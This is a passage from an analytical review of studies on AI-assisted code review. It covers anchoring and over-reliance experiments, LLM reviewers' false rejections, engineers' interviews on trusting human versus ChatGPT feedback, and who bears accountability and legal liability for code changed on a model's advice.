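The developers reviewed six small programs, including a maze generator, a stopwatch and a to-do list. Each program had a Java and a Python version, and the twelve versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines. The researchers planted 48 faults in them, one to seven per version, and avoided obvious ones such as bugs that crash the program. About two thirds of the Python faults and three quarters of the Java ones were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the program. The rest made the program do something wrong.

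In the first condition, reviewers worked without an AI review. In the second, they started from a review that ChatGPT generated with GPT-4. They could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started from a review that correctly covered every planted fault. The researchers wrote this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told participants it was automatically generated.

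The researchers asked each developer to review three programs, one in each condition. Because not everyone finished, the analysis uses 24 reviews per condition, chosen so that each program appears the same number of times in every condition.

### A fault in the number converter

One of the programs converts decimal numbers into binary, octal, hexadecimal and Roman numerals. The researchers changed the hexadecimal conversion to use base 8 instead of base 16, so 255 becomes "377" rather than "FF". The program doesn't crash, and its output looks plausible. The output is even correct for 0 to 7, because both bases write those numbers the same way.

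ChatGPT's review did not mention this fault, so reviewers who started from it had to find the fault themselves, as did those with no AI review. The complete review identified the fault and gave the corrected call, `decimalToAnyBase(num, 16)`. Reviewers who had it could confirm the fault by reading one line or trying one number, but they still had to decide whether the rest of the program was sound.

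### More comments, but no more of the planted faults

| | No AI review | ChatGPT review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the reviewer kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| All issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults reported | median 50% | median 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
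| Total time in minutes, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers kept an average of 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. The means in the table give 81%, presumably because the 89% figure weights every review equally, regardless of how many issues it contained.

Final reviews that started from ChatGPT's comments listed about four more issues than those written from scratch, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.011). They were also longer, at about 28 sentences compared with 16.

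The extra issues were mostly minor. Two developers who had not taken part rated the severity of issues from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, compared with 1.8 for other issues that people found without AI and 1.6 for other issues that ChatGPT raised. One of the low-rated comments described a method's logic as sound and suggested adding notes to explain it. The two raters agreed only weakly (weighted kappa 0.315), so the small gap between 1.8 and 1.6 means little.

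Tufano and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's review helped reviewers find more low-severity issues but not more high-severity ones. By "high-severity" they mean the planted faults, most of which were maintainability problems, so the experiment doesn't separately show whether the AI review helped reviewers find serious bugs.

After the researchers adjusted for the program, the reviewer's experience and other factors, the odds of reporting a planted fault were almost exactly the same with ChatGPT's review as without it. But the standard error is large enough that the odds with the review could plausibly be anywhere from about half to about twice the odds without it, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

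### Why a complete review saved no time

The third condition tests whether inaccuracy is the only reason AI reviews fail to save time. Its reviewers were given an accurate AI review, but on average they took 15 minutes longer than those without one. None of the differences in time was statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors, so the result shows no sign of a saving but doesn't prove a delay.

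Reviewers could not know that the AI review was complete. They had to check each comment against the code and kept looking for other problems, adding between five and six issues of their own on average. They spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for reviewers who started without a review. Maddila and colleagues also found that reviews at Meta took longer when reviewers felt they had to check AI-written fixes.

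An accurate AI review can save checking time only if the reviewer has reason to expect it to be accurate. Someone who has used a reliable tool for months might check less, but the participants were new to this one. Their confidence in their final reviews hardly differed between conditions either. Tufano and colleagues suggest that confidence depends mainly on understanding the program, and that a list of problems doesn't help a reviewer understand it.

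### Anchoring and over-reliance

Anchoring can narrow a reviewer's search even if every comment is correct. Over-reliance means accepting the tool's review without enough checking. It does harm when a comment is wrong or when the reviewer assumes that code the tool didn't flag is fine.

Keeping 89% of the comments is not evidence of over-reliance, since keeping a valid comment is reasonable. Reviewers dropped some of ChatGPT's comments, but the researchers did not establish which of its comments were wrong, so it is unclear whether reviewers dropped the right ones. In the complete review, every comment was correct, so keeping them all was the right decision.

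The narrower search is more worrying. The 24 reviews written without an AI review covered 484 different lines in total. The 24 written with ChatGPT's review covered 371, about 23% fewer, although a typical review covered a similar number of lines in each condition. Tufano and colleagues illustrate this with three reviews of the number converter from each of these two conditions. The reviewers without AI raised eight issues in places where neither of the other two in their group had commented, while those with ChatGPT's review raised three such issues.

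Part of this narrowing is automatic, because reviewers who keep the same supplied comments will comment on the same lines. The planted faults are a better test. ChatGPT's reviews reported 42% of them on average, and people working alone found about 50%. With 100 faults, reviewers who kept the 42 on ChatGPT's list and searched as thoroughly as people working alone would have found 29 of the other 58, for a total of 71, assuming those 58 were no harder to find. Reviewers given the list actually reported about 50.

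This fits anchoring, but the missed faults may not have been equally hard to find. If people also tend to overlook the faults that ChatGPT missed, the total could be near 50 even if reviewers tried just as hard. Comparing the two groups fault by fault would help, but Tufano and colleagues report only the totals. Their software logged actions such as opening files and editing, so the logs don't show whether a reviewer read a line and saw nothing wrong or never looked at it.

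The data therefore support a narrower set of findings more firmly than any cause. Anchoring is a likely cause, but reviewers may also have consciously stopped early because they already had a long list. Some may have assumed that the tool had covered the rest, the form of over-reliance that a Beko respondent described to Cihan and colleagues. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 46% of developers were often worried that over-reliance on AI makes reviews shallower.

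Directing attention can also help. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli tested how existing comments affect the next reviewer in an experiment with 85 developers. According to Tufano and colleagues' summary, visible comments can help reviewers find certain types of bug they would otherwise overlook. For instance, a comment about a missing check might remind someone to look for other missing checks.

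Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the AI review only after they have finished their own. A developer at WirelessCar suggested a similar order. This should keep the AI's comments from anchoring the reviewer's first search for problems, but it would lose any time the tool might have saved. The experiment did not test this order.

### How far the results apply

The participants reviewed whole programs they had never seen, while a working reviewer usually examines a change to code the team knows. Someone who knows the code may depend less on a supplied list. The programs were also short enough to read in full. In a pull request with thousands of changed lines, a reviewer can't read everything with equal care, so an AI review could narrow the search more, or do more to direct it to the right place.

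No colleague was waiting for the review, and a missed fault would not have caused a failure for anyone. Reviewers might check more carefully when their name is on an approval, or less carefully when they have ten more reviews to do. Each person also used the tool for only about an hour, which is too short to show whether people check less carefully once they use it regularly.

All the participants acted as reviewers, so the experiment doesn't show how authors respond to AI comments on their own code, which is the more common arrangement in the public projects and company deployments. Authors may be better at spotting a mistaken comment because they know what they meant the code to do, but they may also be less likely to look for problems the tool hasn't mentioned.

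### Experiments with correct and incorrect advice

To measure over-reliance, researchers have to deliberately give developers some wrong advice. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) did this with 385 participants in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*. Each participant reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed code revision, which they had to accept or reject. Only some of the revisions were correct. The researchers also varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the revision was labeled as written by a human or an AI.

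Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, and this effect was statistically significant. Labeling a revision as human or AI had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and there was no clear sign that complexity mattered more under one label than the other. People seem to accept bad suggestions partly because the code is hard to evaluate, whether the suggestions come from a human or an AI.

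The result is also relevant to public projects, where developers adopt AI suggestions far less often than human ones. If the label alone discouraged developers, it should have made some difference in the experiment. The gap more likely comes from the suggestions' content and from a colleague's authority, which a label in an experiment doesn't carry. Still, a non-significant result can't rule out a modest effect of the label.

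*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 34 people who knew Python, about half of them working software developers. Each participant saw nine small pull requests, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o to accept or reject it. Three recommendations came alone, three came with review comments, and three came with comments and detailed explanations attached to the code.

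| What participants saw | Trust from 1 to 5 | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| Recommendation and comments | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| Recommendation, comments and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77.5% |

Participants gave the highest trust ratings when they had detailed explanations, but they agreed with the AI most often when they had only the comments. Gao and colleagues suggest that a fuller explanation gives people more to object to. One participant accepted a change against the AI's advice because its argument seemed to contradict its conclusion. The evidence for this idea is thin because the differences between the two conditions with comments were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A programming error also made some pull requests appear more often in one condition than in another.

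Every AI recommendation in this experiment matched the project's decision, so disagreeing with the AI always counted as a mistake. The study therefore can't show whether explanations help people catch bad advice or make it more convincing. Gao and colleagues propose testing this next, with correct and flawed recommendations at each level of explanation.

### False alarms that developers have to catch

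The harm from over-reliance depends on how often the tools are wrong. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five models on more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one. The models read the task and the code, without running anything, and judged whether the code met the requirement. The researchers asked for a verdict alone, then a verdict with an explanation, and finally a verdict, an explanation and a fix.

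The table gives the share of correct solutions that each model wrongly rejected on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

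Jin and Chen call this overcorrection. Asking for a fix as well as an explanation made all five models reject more correct code than asking for a verdict alone did, but they also accepted fewer buggy solutions. On HumanEval, GPT-4o went from accepting four buggy solutions to accepting none, and from rejecting 43 correct solutions to rejecting 120.

In about 48% of the false rejections, the model claimed a general error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement it had added itself. A developer can often dismiss an invented requirement by rereading the task, but disproving a vague claim about logic may require working through the whole function.

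When the models rightly rejected buggy code, their explanations nearly always described the symptom correctly, such as a wrong output, but identified the type of mistake in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks. In one example, a function that counted digits stopped at the wrong value, 12, but the model described the problem as missing logic. A developer who trusted that explanation might add code when they only needed to change a number.

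Running the code catches many false rejections, where a model rejects correct code. Jin and Chen ran the original program and the model's proposed fix on the same tests, and overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or broke something. This cut false rejections on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3% on average across the five models, though most models also accepted slightly more bugs. The method needs good tests, which a real project may not have for the code under review.

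### Faults that newer reviewers miss

These models are now old, and recent reviewers can run code themselves. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to Django, a Python web framework. AI agents had written the changes, and all had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Depending on the model and its effort setting, the reviewers rejected 6% to 20% of the correct changes and accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong ones.

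False alarms were much rarer than in Jin and Chen's study, but the tasks and tools differ too much to credit the newer models alone. Reviewers accepted wrong changes at a high rate partly because the study used changes that had already passed one set of tests. Some of the 55 changes labelled wrong may also have been right to accept, since for 32 of them the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Shen works for a company that develops an AI review tool.

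*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, with bugs that people had found and fixed. The best reviewer, which ran on Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they had found only afterwards. The second figure is strong evidence that such a tool can catch bugs that human review misses. However, the test doesn't count false alarms, and performance dropped sharply on private code from a large company.

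If an AI tool finds enough bugs, its review can help even when the reviewer searches narrowly. Suppose a change contains ten bugs and a reviewer working alone would find five. If the AI lists four and the reviewer adds only one, as roughly happened with GPT-4, the total is still five. If the AI lists seven and the reviewer looks no further, the team catches two more bugs than the reviewer would have caught alone. A reviewer who kept searching and found half of the remaining three would bring the total to eight or nine.

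The remaining bugs may also be the ones that most need a human reviewer. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers did worse on large, varied changes and on bugs that depend on code elsewhere in the project. Reviewers who know the project are well placed to find such bugs, but only if they look beyond the lines the AI flagged.

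## Interviews on how engineers judge AI feedback

Interviews can reveal more than experiments about how developers decide which comments to accept. *Engagement in Code Review* interviewed 20 software engineers about reviews of their own code, some by other engineers and one by ChatGPT. The participants worked in fields including aviation and finance, and their experience ranged from one year to more than ten.

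### Peer and AI reviews of the same code

The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Prolific doesn't check whether someone who claims to be a software engineer is one, so the researchers screened 500 people with a programming task and other questions. They chose the 20 participants from the 353 who passed. Each participant submitted code they had written, and two or three other participants reviewed it in writing. Participants didn't know who had reviewed their code.

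The researchers then gave the same code to ChatGPT 4o, told it that it was an expert in the programming language, and asked for a "thorough review". In September 2024, they interviewed each engineer, first about the peer reviews and then about ChatGPT's. The engineers knew which review was the model's. *Human and Machine* (Alami and Ernst, 2025) reports the results of this first phase. In August 2025, 15 of the 20 engineers returned to discuss a new ChatGPT review of the same code, tailored to the preferences they had expressed.

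### From first reaction to decision

The researchers describe a process in which an engineer first reacts to the tone of a comment and, if it hurts, has to deal with that feeling. The engineer then considers how to respond, given their relationship with the reviewer and what the team regards as acceptable. In the next step, which the researchers call sense-making, the engineer compares the comment with what they know about the code. Finally, the engineer changes the code, disputes the comment or leaves the code as it is. These steps can overlap, since talking to a reviewer may both clarify the comment and make it hurt less.

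One engineer said he fixes anything that is clearly an error. For other suggestions, he checks whether they make sense to him, explains why he wrote the code as he did, and changes it if the reviewer has a better argument. Another worked through the comments alone and decided to keep some methods that a reviewer had called unused, because other code might need them later.

A tech lead who works in finance in Canada went through the whole process. He found one peer's review harsh. He said he would still discuss it with the reviewer, but he would be guarded, choose his words carefully and ask about the thinking behind the comments. He hoped they could agree. The researchers inferred from his interview that he would take unsettled points to the team and adopt only part of the advice.

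He preferred ChatGPT's review because it was better organised and more neutral, and because he could disagree with it without upsetting anyone. He said he would decide what to do with its suggestions as he would with a colleague's. The model mainly spared him the work of managing a difficult conversation. A year later he liked the new review even more, calling it "very straight to the point", but he still saw AI as "part of the toolbox", not a replacement for colleagues.

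### The emotional cost of criticism

Thirteen of the 20 engineers said they would deal with harsh criticism by talking to the reviewer. Either 11 or 12, depending on the table in the paper, would reframe the criticism as help with the code instead of an attack on them. Two avoided harsh reviewers by not asking them for reviews, and two tended to become defensive and argue for their original solution. Several used more than one of these approaches.

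One engineer who reframed criticism said she makes herself believe the reviewer means well, because otherwise she would "get very hurt". She also wrote the review that the tech lead found harsh and one that another participant called "brutal", so two of the clearest examples of painful peer criticism come from one reviewer writing to strangers. Colleagues may be gentler with each other, and one participant said that comments from someone she knows are easier to take.

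ChatGPT's polite tone made most of this effort unnecessary. One engineer said its feedback was easier to accept because it would never be harsh. Another valued it as "unbiased, unfiltered criticism", although a polite tone doesn't show that a review is unbiased.

Peer reviews also had emotional benefits that ChatGPT's lacked. One engineer was so impressed by the care in a peer's review that he felt ashamed of the one he had written in return. Another found it "heartwarming" that somebody had taken the time to understand her code, whereas ChatGPT had spent about a second on it. A third thought it only fair to keep an open mind when reviewers had put in so much effort. People probably feel less obliged to a model.

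*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590 in the summer of 2026. Of the reviewers asked, 31% agreed that code authors now take their comments less personally than before AI-assisted coding, 12% disagreed, and most did neither. AI reviewers may not be the only cause of this change, since authors may also care less about criticism of code that an AI wrote for them.

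The same interviews show that AI comments can still cause bad feeling. A polite tone removes one cause of hurt feelings, but it doesn't make up for wasted time. One developer described an agent that left a "shotgun blast" of comments on a colleague's pull request, some of which may have been wrong. The developer was embarrassed when an agent did this in their name, and tended to take it personally when they received such comments themselves. In the survey, 19% said that pull request authors expressed frustration with AI comments at least half the time. Participants in the ChatGPT study each read a single review in private, so they didn't face a public flood of comments.

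### The effort of reading and checking

Several engineers found ChatGPT's first reviews harder work than their peers' reviews. One said peers named a problem and suggested a solution, while ChatGPT's review took "more time and mental effort to analyze". Another had to filter out explanations of code he had written himself. A third worried about the "signal to noise ratio", because any of the points could be valid but he couldn't tell how many deserved serious thought.

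Some of the extra reading was praise. A few engineers liked being told what they had done well, but one senior developer said praise wasn't useful to him because he only wanted to fix problems.

The study's design probably contributed to these complaints. The researchers asked the model for a thorough review, which tends to produce a long answer, and gave it only the submitted code. They also relied on participants' own accounts of their effort and did not time them.

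Even so, developers have similar complaints about the tools they use at work. In the 2026 survey, 53% said that, at least half the time, AI comments were too wordy or complex. The figure was 39% for too many comments and 28% for comments that were difficult or time-consuming to verify. At WirelessCar, Aðalsteinsson and colleagues saw reviewers struggle to find the important points in their assistant's long summaries. One reviewer wanted the assistant to give the file, the line number and a short, specific comment.

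### What engineers check before they trust a comment

Engineers in the ChatGPT study said they check whether a comment is correct before following it. One always verified ChatGPT's claims, and another said he would not "blindly trust it". In the 2026 survey, 89% of developers who saw AI comments on pull requests they reviewed said they had checked whether such comments were valid or relevant. This figure doesn't show how many comments they checked or how carefully.

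A correct comment may still not suit the project. One engineer said that parts of ChatGPT's review called things wrong that were "not exactly wrong with the given context". Another pointed out that the model wouldn't know his future plans for the code. The peer reviewers in this study were strangers, so they probably knew little about the project either. When participants praised human reviewers for understanding the context, they may have been thinking of their colleagues.

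Giving a tool more information doesn't completely solve this problem. The assistant at WirelessCar could already search the code and the task description, but developers there still wanted it to have architectural documents, internal conventions and related projects. In the larger survey, 32% of respondents said AI comments lacked unwritten project knowledge at least half the time.

Engineers also considered the scope of a review and the reasons given for its comments. A senior developer wanted to hear only about things that needed fixing. Another wanted to know where the code went wrong, why it was inefficient and how to improve it. The code's author can check a stated reason, but a model can give a convincing reason for a mistaken comment. One developer in the 2026 interviews had seen colleagues introduce problems by following AI comments that made sense only "superficially".

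With colleagues, engineers can also rely on what they know about the person. One said he would assume a more senior reviewer knew what they were talking about, but might "argue a bit" with someone less senior. Another said he has at least a general idea of how much his peers know, but would have to validate everything from ChatGPT. A third thought ChatGPT became unreliable on advanced topics. Most people can't tell in advance which topics those are, though they often know which parts of a system a colleague understands best.

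Relying on a colleague's reputation saves effort but can also make people less careful. One participant said he sometimes gives a senior developer only one or two suggestions before approving the change. Developers could similarly accept a senior colleague's mistaken comment because of who wrote it.

Trust can also come from features that have little to do with accuracy. The tech lead said that the second ChatGPT review's neutral, professional tone would build his trust. At WirelessCar, one reviewer was pleased that the assistant had caught exactly what he was looking for in a file. Agreement with an experienced reviewer is reasonable evidence that a tool works, but it is harder to use for judging comments about things the reviewer has missed, which are often the most useful ones.

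### A shorter review tailored to each engineer

For the second phase, the researchers tested several ChatGPT prompts on samples of the participants' code. In the final prompt, they told ChatGPT to act as a senior software engineer and specified the review's format, tone and purpose, and how much mental effort it should take to read. They chose these settings for each engineer, so one might get short bullet points listing only errors, while another might also get explanations to learn from.

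Most of the 15 returning engineers preferred the new review. These five had complained about the first one:

| Engineer | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Senior JavaScript developer | Explained code he already understood | Preferred the new format |
| Senior TypeScript developer | Included praise that gave him no value | Less wordy and easier to digest |
| Java developer | Took more effort than the peer reviews | Explained each problem concisely and showed a fix |
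| Python developer | Bloated and unaware of the context | Matched his preferences well |
| Senior Python developer | Too long for someone of her experience | Clean, but she wanted more detail |

The last engineer's comments show how hard it is to choose the right length, even for one person. Another participant disliked the emojis and found the section on best practices too short. One engineer needed only the problem and the fix from a model, but would welcome more detail and reasoning from a human.

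The shorter, easier review may also have left out valid points. One engineer noticed that the first review "had more things" in it, and the researchers did not compare how many correct comments each version contained.

The new instructions changed structure, length and tone at once, so the study can't show which change mattered most. Almost a year had also passed, and the engineers may have grown more used to AI in that time. The interviewers asked the engineers whether the new feedback had changed their view of its usefulness or clarity, which may have encouraged them to report an improvement.

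The 2026 survey suggests that developers find adjusting the length, tone or format of AI comments less helpful than other improvements. About a quarter had used or seen instructions that did this, but few rated it among the most helpful strategies. The researchers estimated a 1% chance that a developer would rank it first, compared with 20% for running several passes or agents on one pull request and 11% for adding a project's or team's own expectations to the instructions. Those two strategies aim to make the comments more accurate. The low ranking fits the evidence from public projects, where a comment's clarity and length were only weakly linked to what happened to it.

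### Willingness to adopt and actual adoption

Engineers said they were more willing to act on the second ChatGPT review. One intended to keep using reviews like it. Another said she would implement the useful suggestions "right away" and return later to those she had questions about. The researchers concluded that engineers are more likely to adopt a review if it is easier to read, provided they also think it is correct and suits the code.

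The researchers did not observe anyone adopting a suggestion. They used the interviews to infer both the outcome, which the paper lists as "partial" adoption for all 20 engineers, and how quickly each person would settle the comments. They rated one engineer's pace as moderate because he preferred to negotiate, and another's as fast because they preferred to reframe criticism. The paper's finding that people who decide alone are faster is therefore partly a result of how the researchers assigned the ratings.

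Saying yes to a suggestion in a paid interview also takes very little effort. At work, the same engineer would have to edit and test the code, perhaps with a deadline approaching and many other comments waiting. Engineers can welcome AI reviews and still reject most of the suggestions in them, so a general willingness to use AI feedback is consistent with the low adoption rates in public projects.

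Participants knew which review was the model's, so their opinions of AI may have influenced how they judged the text. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues found no clear effect of labeling the source on decisions, but they did not measure hurt feelings or the sense of owing a colleague a reply. A stronger test would show code authors the same comments labeled as either human or AI, include some that are wrong, and record what the authors change.

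It is also unclear how much the better review reduced the preference for human reviewers. *Engagement in Code Review* reports that this preference remained in the second phase, but some of its evidence is older. The paper dates a remark calling ChatGPT a "faceless chat box" to the second phase, although Alami and Ernst had already published the remark in January 2025 and credited it to a different participant. It also dates the comment about a heartwarming peer review to the second phase, but the engineer who made that comment did not return for that phase.

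The 2026 survey gives another reason to be cautious about what people say they do. Only 4% of developers said they mostly ignored AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed, but 45% said pull request authors failed to engage with AI comments at least half the time. Authors and reviewers may behave differently, and an author can fix a problem without replying. Still, developers seem to see others ignoring AI comments much more often than they report doing so themselves.

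## Who answers for code changed on a model's advice

If a change fails after a colleague approved it, the code's author and the colleague can both expect questions, but an author whose only reviewer was a language model may have to answer alone. Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) examined how this difference affects engineers' felt accountability, their sense of having to answer for the code, in *Accountability in Code Review*. They interviewed 16 software engineers and then ran focus groups in which 23 others discussed reviews by people and reviews by ChatGPT.

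### Why engineers feel accountable for their code

The researchers held the interviews in October 2023 and January 2024. They reanalysed twelve that they had already used in an earlier study of accountability, this time with code review in mind. They asked about team rules, colleagues' expectations and occasions when someone had fallen short, but avoided asking directly about motives. They identified four motives from the answers.

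| Motive | What it means | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Personal standards | Setting yourself a higher standard than the team requires | A banking engineer wants to know that he did his best |
| Professional integrity | Following agreed standards even if nobody enforces them | A tech lead wants her code to outlast her time on the project |
| Pride in the code | Getting satisfaction from good work | An engineer treats her own happiness with the code as the reward |
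| Reputation | Wanting others to see you as a good developer | A developer wants to stay out of the bottom fifth of the team |

Alami and colleagues call all four "intrinsic drivers", but reputation depends on what other people think. The developer in the last row was imagining a company that had to cut 20% of its staff. Standards and integrity don't depend on other people's opinions. An engineer in Portugal said that senior managers only want results and that "no one will ask me if the code is not clean". She felt accountable anyway, because she didn't want to leave the next developers a mess. If a model reviewed her code instead of a colleague, one fewer person would be judging her work, but she would still have that reason to keep it clean.

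Interviewees have an obvious reason to describe themselves as conscientious, so the researchers added the focus groups partly to see whether the motives engineers described in interviews also appeared when they reviewed code together.

### How accountability becomes shared in peer review

The 23 focus-group participants came from the freelancing website Upwork and met online in February 2024 in four groups of five or six. In the first hour of each two-hour session, participants took assigned roles and reviewed short Python programs that the researchers had written. In one group, junior developers reviewed senior colleagues' code, and in another, the comments were visible outside the team. The third group simulated several teams that depended on one another's code, and the fourth reviewed complex code within a single team.

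Alami and colleagues describe a shift from individual to shared accountability during code review. Authors feel individually accountable while they write the code. Once the review begins, they play down their pride and treat criticism as a chance to improve instead of a challenge to their integrity, though they still want to show high standards and earn their colleagues' respect. By the end, author and reviewer both feel accountable for the code. One participant said that after approving a change, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author".

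The evidence that engineers share accountability is stronger than the evidence that a review causes the shift from individual to shared accountability. The researchers point to a change in language, from "myself" in the interviews to "we" in the focus groups. But the interviews and focus groups involved different people, and the focus groups were discussing a joint task. One interviewee, who had not taken part in any group review, also said that senior colleagues who pass faulty code share accountability for it, so engineers may already hold this view before a review. The focus groups also consisted of paid freelancers who would never have to maintain the code together.

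### When ChatGPT is the reviewer

In the second hour, the groups discussed ChatGPT (GPT-4) reviews of code that eighteen participants had submitted from their own professional or open-source work. The other five participants only joined the discussion.

Several participants were impressed by the reviews, and one said ChatGPT had raised security issues he might not have thought of. Even so, Alami and colleagues conclude that a model's review disrupts the move to shared accountability, for four reasons. A model cannot answer for its advice. It offers no human contact, and one participant said such contact makes him feel more accountable. Its praise brings no recognition from colleagues. Participants also didn't trust it enough to treat it as an equal, partly because it had not seen the rest of their code.

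The last reason may have weakened since early 2024, because newer reviewers can search a whole project. The other three don't depend on how accurate the model is.

Participants disagreed about how review by a model would affect the author's accountability. One said that if a model reviews the code, "I'll be the only person responsible". Another expected less accountability, because nobody's reputation would be at stake. Both could be right, since an author could be solely responsible for the code and still feel that responsibility less strongly than with a human reviewer.

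One participant also expected to take ChatGPT's suggestions less seriously than a coworker's because nobody can hold the model accountable, and another thought they might ignore its suggestions unless the problem was very big. This could be one reason authors on GitHub adopt fewer AI suggestions than human ones, although Singh and colleagues found no clear effect from the label alone.

The design makes it hard to say how much of the difference came from ChatGPT. Every group spent an hour discussing peer review and accountability to colleagues before the model came up. The code differed too, since peers reviewed the researchers' examples and ChatGPT reviewed participants' real work. The researchers asked how accountable participants would feel, but did not measure what participants did with the comments.

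### Can an author be accountable to a language model?

Alami and colleagues summarise their finding as "one cannot be accountable to an LLM". The claim draws on an idea from organisational research, that accountability needs an audience with expectations, which judges a person's explanation and responds with a reward or a sanction. The argument has six steps:

1. An author is accountable to a reviewer only if the author expects to have to justify the code to that reviewer.
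2. The reviewer must therefore be able to expect something of the author, judge the justification, and respond in a way that matters to the author.
3. A language model cannot do all of this.
4. So an author cannot be accountable to a language model.
5. Accountability is shared only if the reviewer must also answer for the result, and a model cannot.
6. So when a model replaces the human reviewer, the author is left with sole accountability and feels it less.

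Step 3 is open to challenge. A team can write its expectations into the tool's instructions. A model can assess an author's explanation, as CodeRabbit's tool did when a developer objected that an exact test would fail because of rounding. Administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards a merge, so its verdict can have consequences.

Participants cared most about their colleagues' respect, which an author may lose by dismissing a colleague's comment. Dismissing a model's comment carries no such risk. A model also may not check whether an author's reply is true. In public projects, some authors have told an AI reviewer that they had fixed an issue, but Zhong and colleagues found no matching commit.

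Even if step 4 is right, step 6 doesn't follow, because the author still answers to the team, the employer and the people who use the program, whatever the source of the advice. An AI comment can even give the author more to answer for. Colleagues can usually read it on the pull request, so an author who ignores a serious warning may have to explain that decision to them later.

The argument is therefore strongest when a model replaces the human reviewer entirely, which is close to what the second hour of the focus groups simulated. One participant proposed instead that ChatGPT review the code first and colleagues review it afterwards, which would keep a colleague who shares the accountability.

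Step 6 also leaves out people who hold themselves to account. The engineer in Portugal didn't expect anyone to ask about untidy code, and the banking engineer mainly wanted to be able to live with himself. *Engagement in Code Review*, the later interview study, lists accountability among the values that lead engineers to control their reactions to harsh criticism and keep working on the code. This supports the idea that accountability is partly a personal value, but the finding concerns criticism from peers, so it doesn't show how strong that value remains when a model reviews the code.

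More accountability doesn't always lead to better decisions. Alami and colleagues cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's argument that people who expect to justify a decision sometimes choose whatever is easiest to defend. A developer whose code is under review might apply a doubtful AI suggestion because following a warning is easier to defend than ignoring one. This is a guess, but a plausible one for a team whose managers can see every unresolved comment.

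### Formal responsibility in contracts and policies

GitHub says in its article on code review in the age of AI that the developer who clicks "Merge" is accountable for the code, even if a model wrote part of it. It also says that developers are responsible for code once they commit it. In many teams one person commits a change and another merges it, and GitHub doesn't explain how the two should divide the responsibility. GitHub also has a commercial interest in this view, because it sells Copilot and benefits if customers answer for Copilot's mistakes.

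*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. These documents similarly tend to give customers the rights to the output and the responsibility for using it. GitHub's terms make users fully responsible for Copilot's suggestions, including any that break the law or infringe someone's rights. OpenAI requires users to check whether output is accurate and suitable, with human review where appropriate.

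The documents differ more in who pays if something goes wrong. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer has paid. Cursor requires users to cover certain legal claims against the company. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over its output, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

These contracts govern what a provider and its customer owe each other. The customer is often a company, and the contract doesn't determine which employee should have caught a fault. Treude adds that developers may see the terms only when they open an account, because the products rarely display the obligations. A developer can therefore have a formal duty to check a suggestion without knowing that the duty exists.

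Many open-source projects have adopted their own rules on AI use. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that these policies generally permit AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. The paper also cites research linking such policies to more disclosure and longer review discussions. The policies mainly cover contributions that an AI helped to write. It is less clear what they require of an author who reads an AI review comment and retypes the fix by hand.

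Rahman and colleagues want the person who submits AI-written code to state which claims they checked, what evidence supports them and which questions remain open. They argue that a declaration of responsibility is not enough. These details would give a reviewer something to test, whereas a promise to take responsibility mainly identifies whom to ask after a failure.

Developers largely agree that people must answer for what AI tools do. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) first studied the writings of four prominent programmers who adopted coding agents early. All four treated responsibility as something they could not hand to the agent, but they exercised it differently. Simon Willison emphasised delivering code that he had proved to work, while Peter Steinberger oversaw the overall design and checked selected parts.

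Ververs and colleagues then surveyed developers in August and September 2026 and analysed 242 responses. Users and non-users of coding agents agreed almost unanimously that developers need to be held accountable for an agent's mistakes. Users also overwhelmingly accepted that the agent, the human or both could have caused a mistake in agent-written code. So most respondents don't seem to think a developer must have caused an error to be answerable for it.

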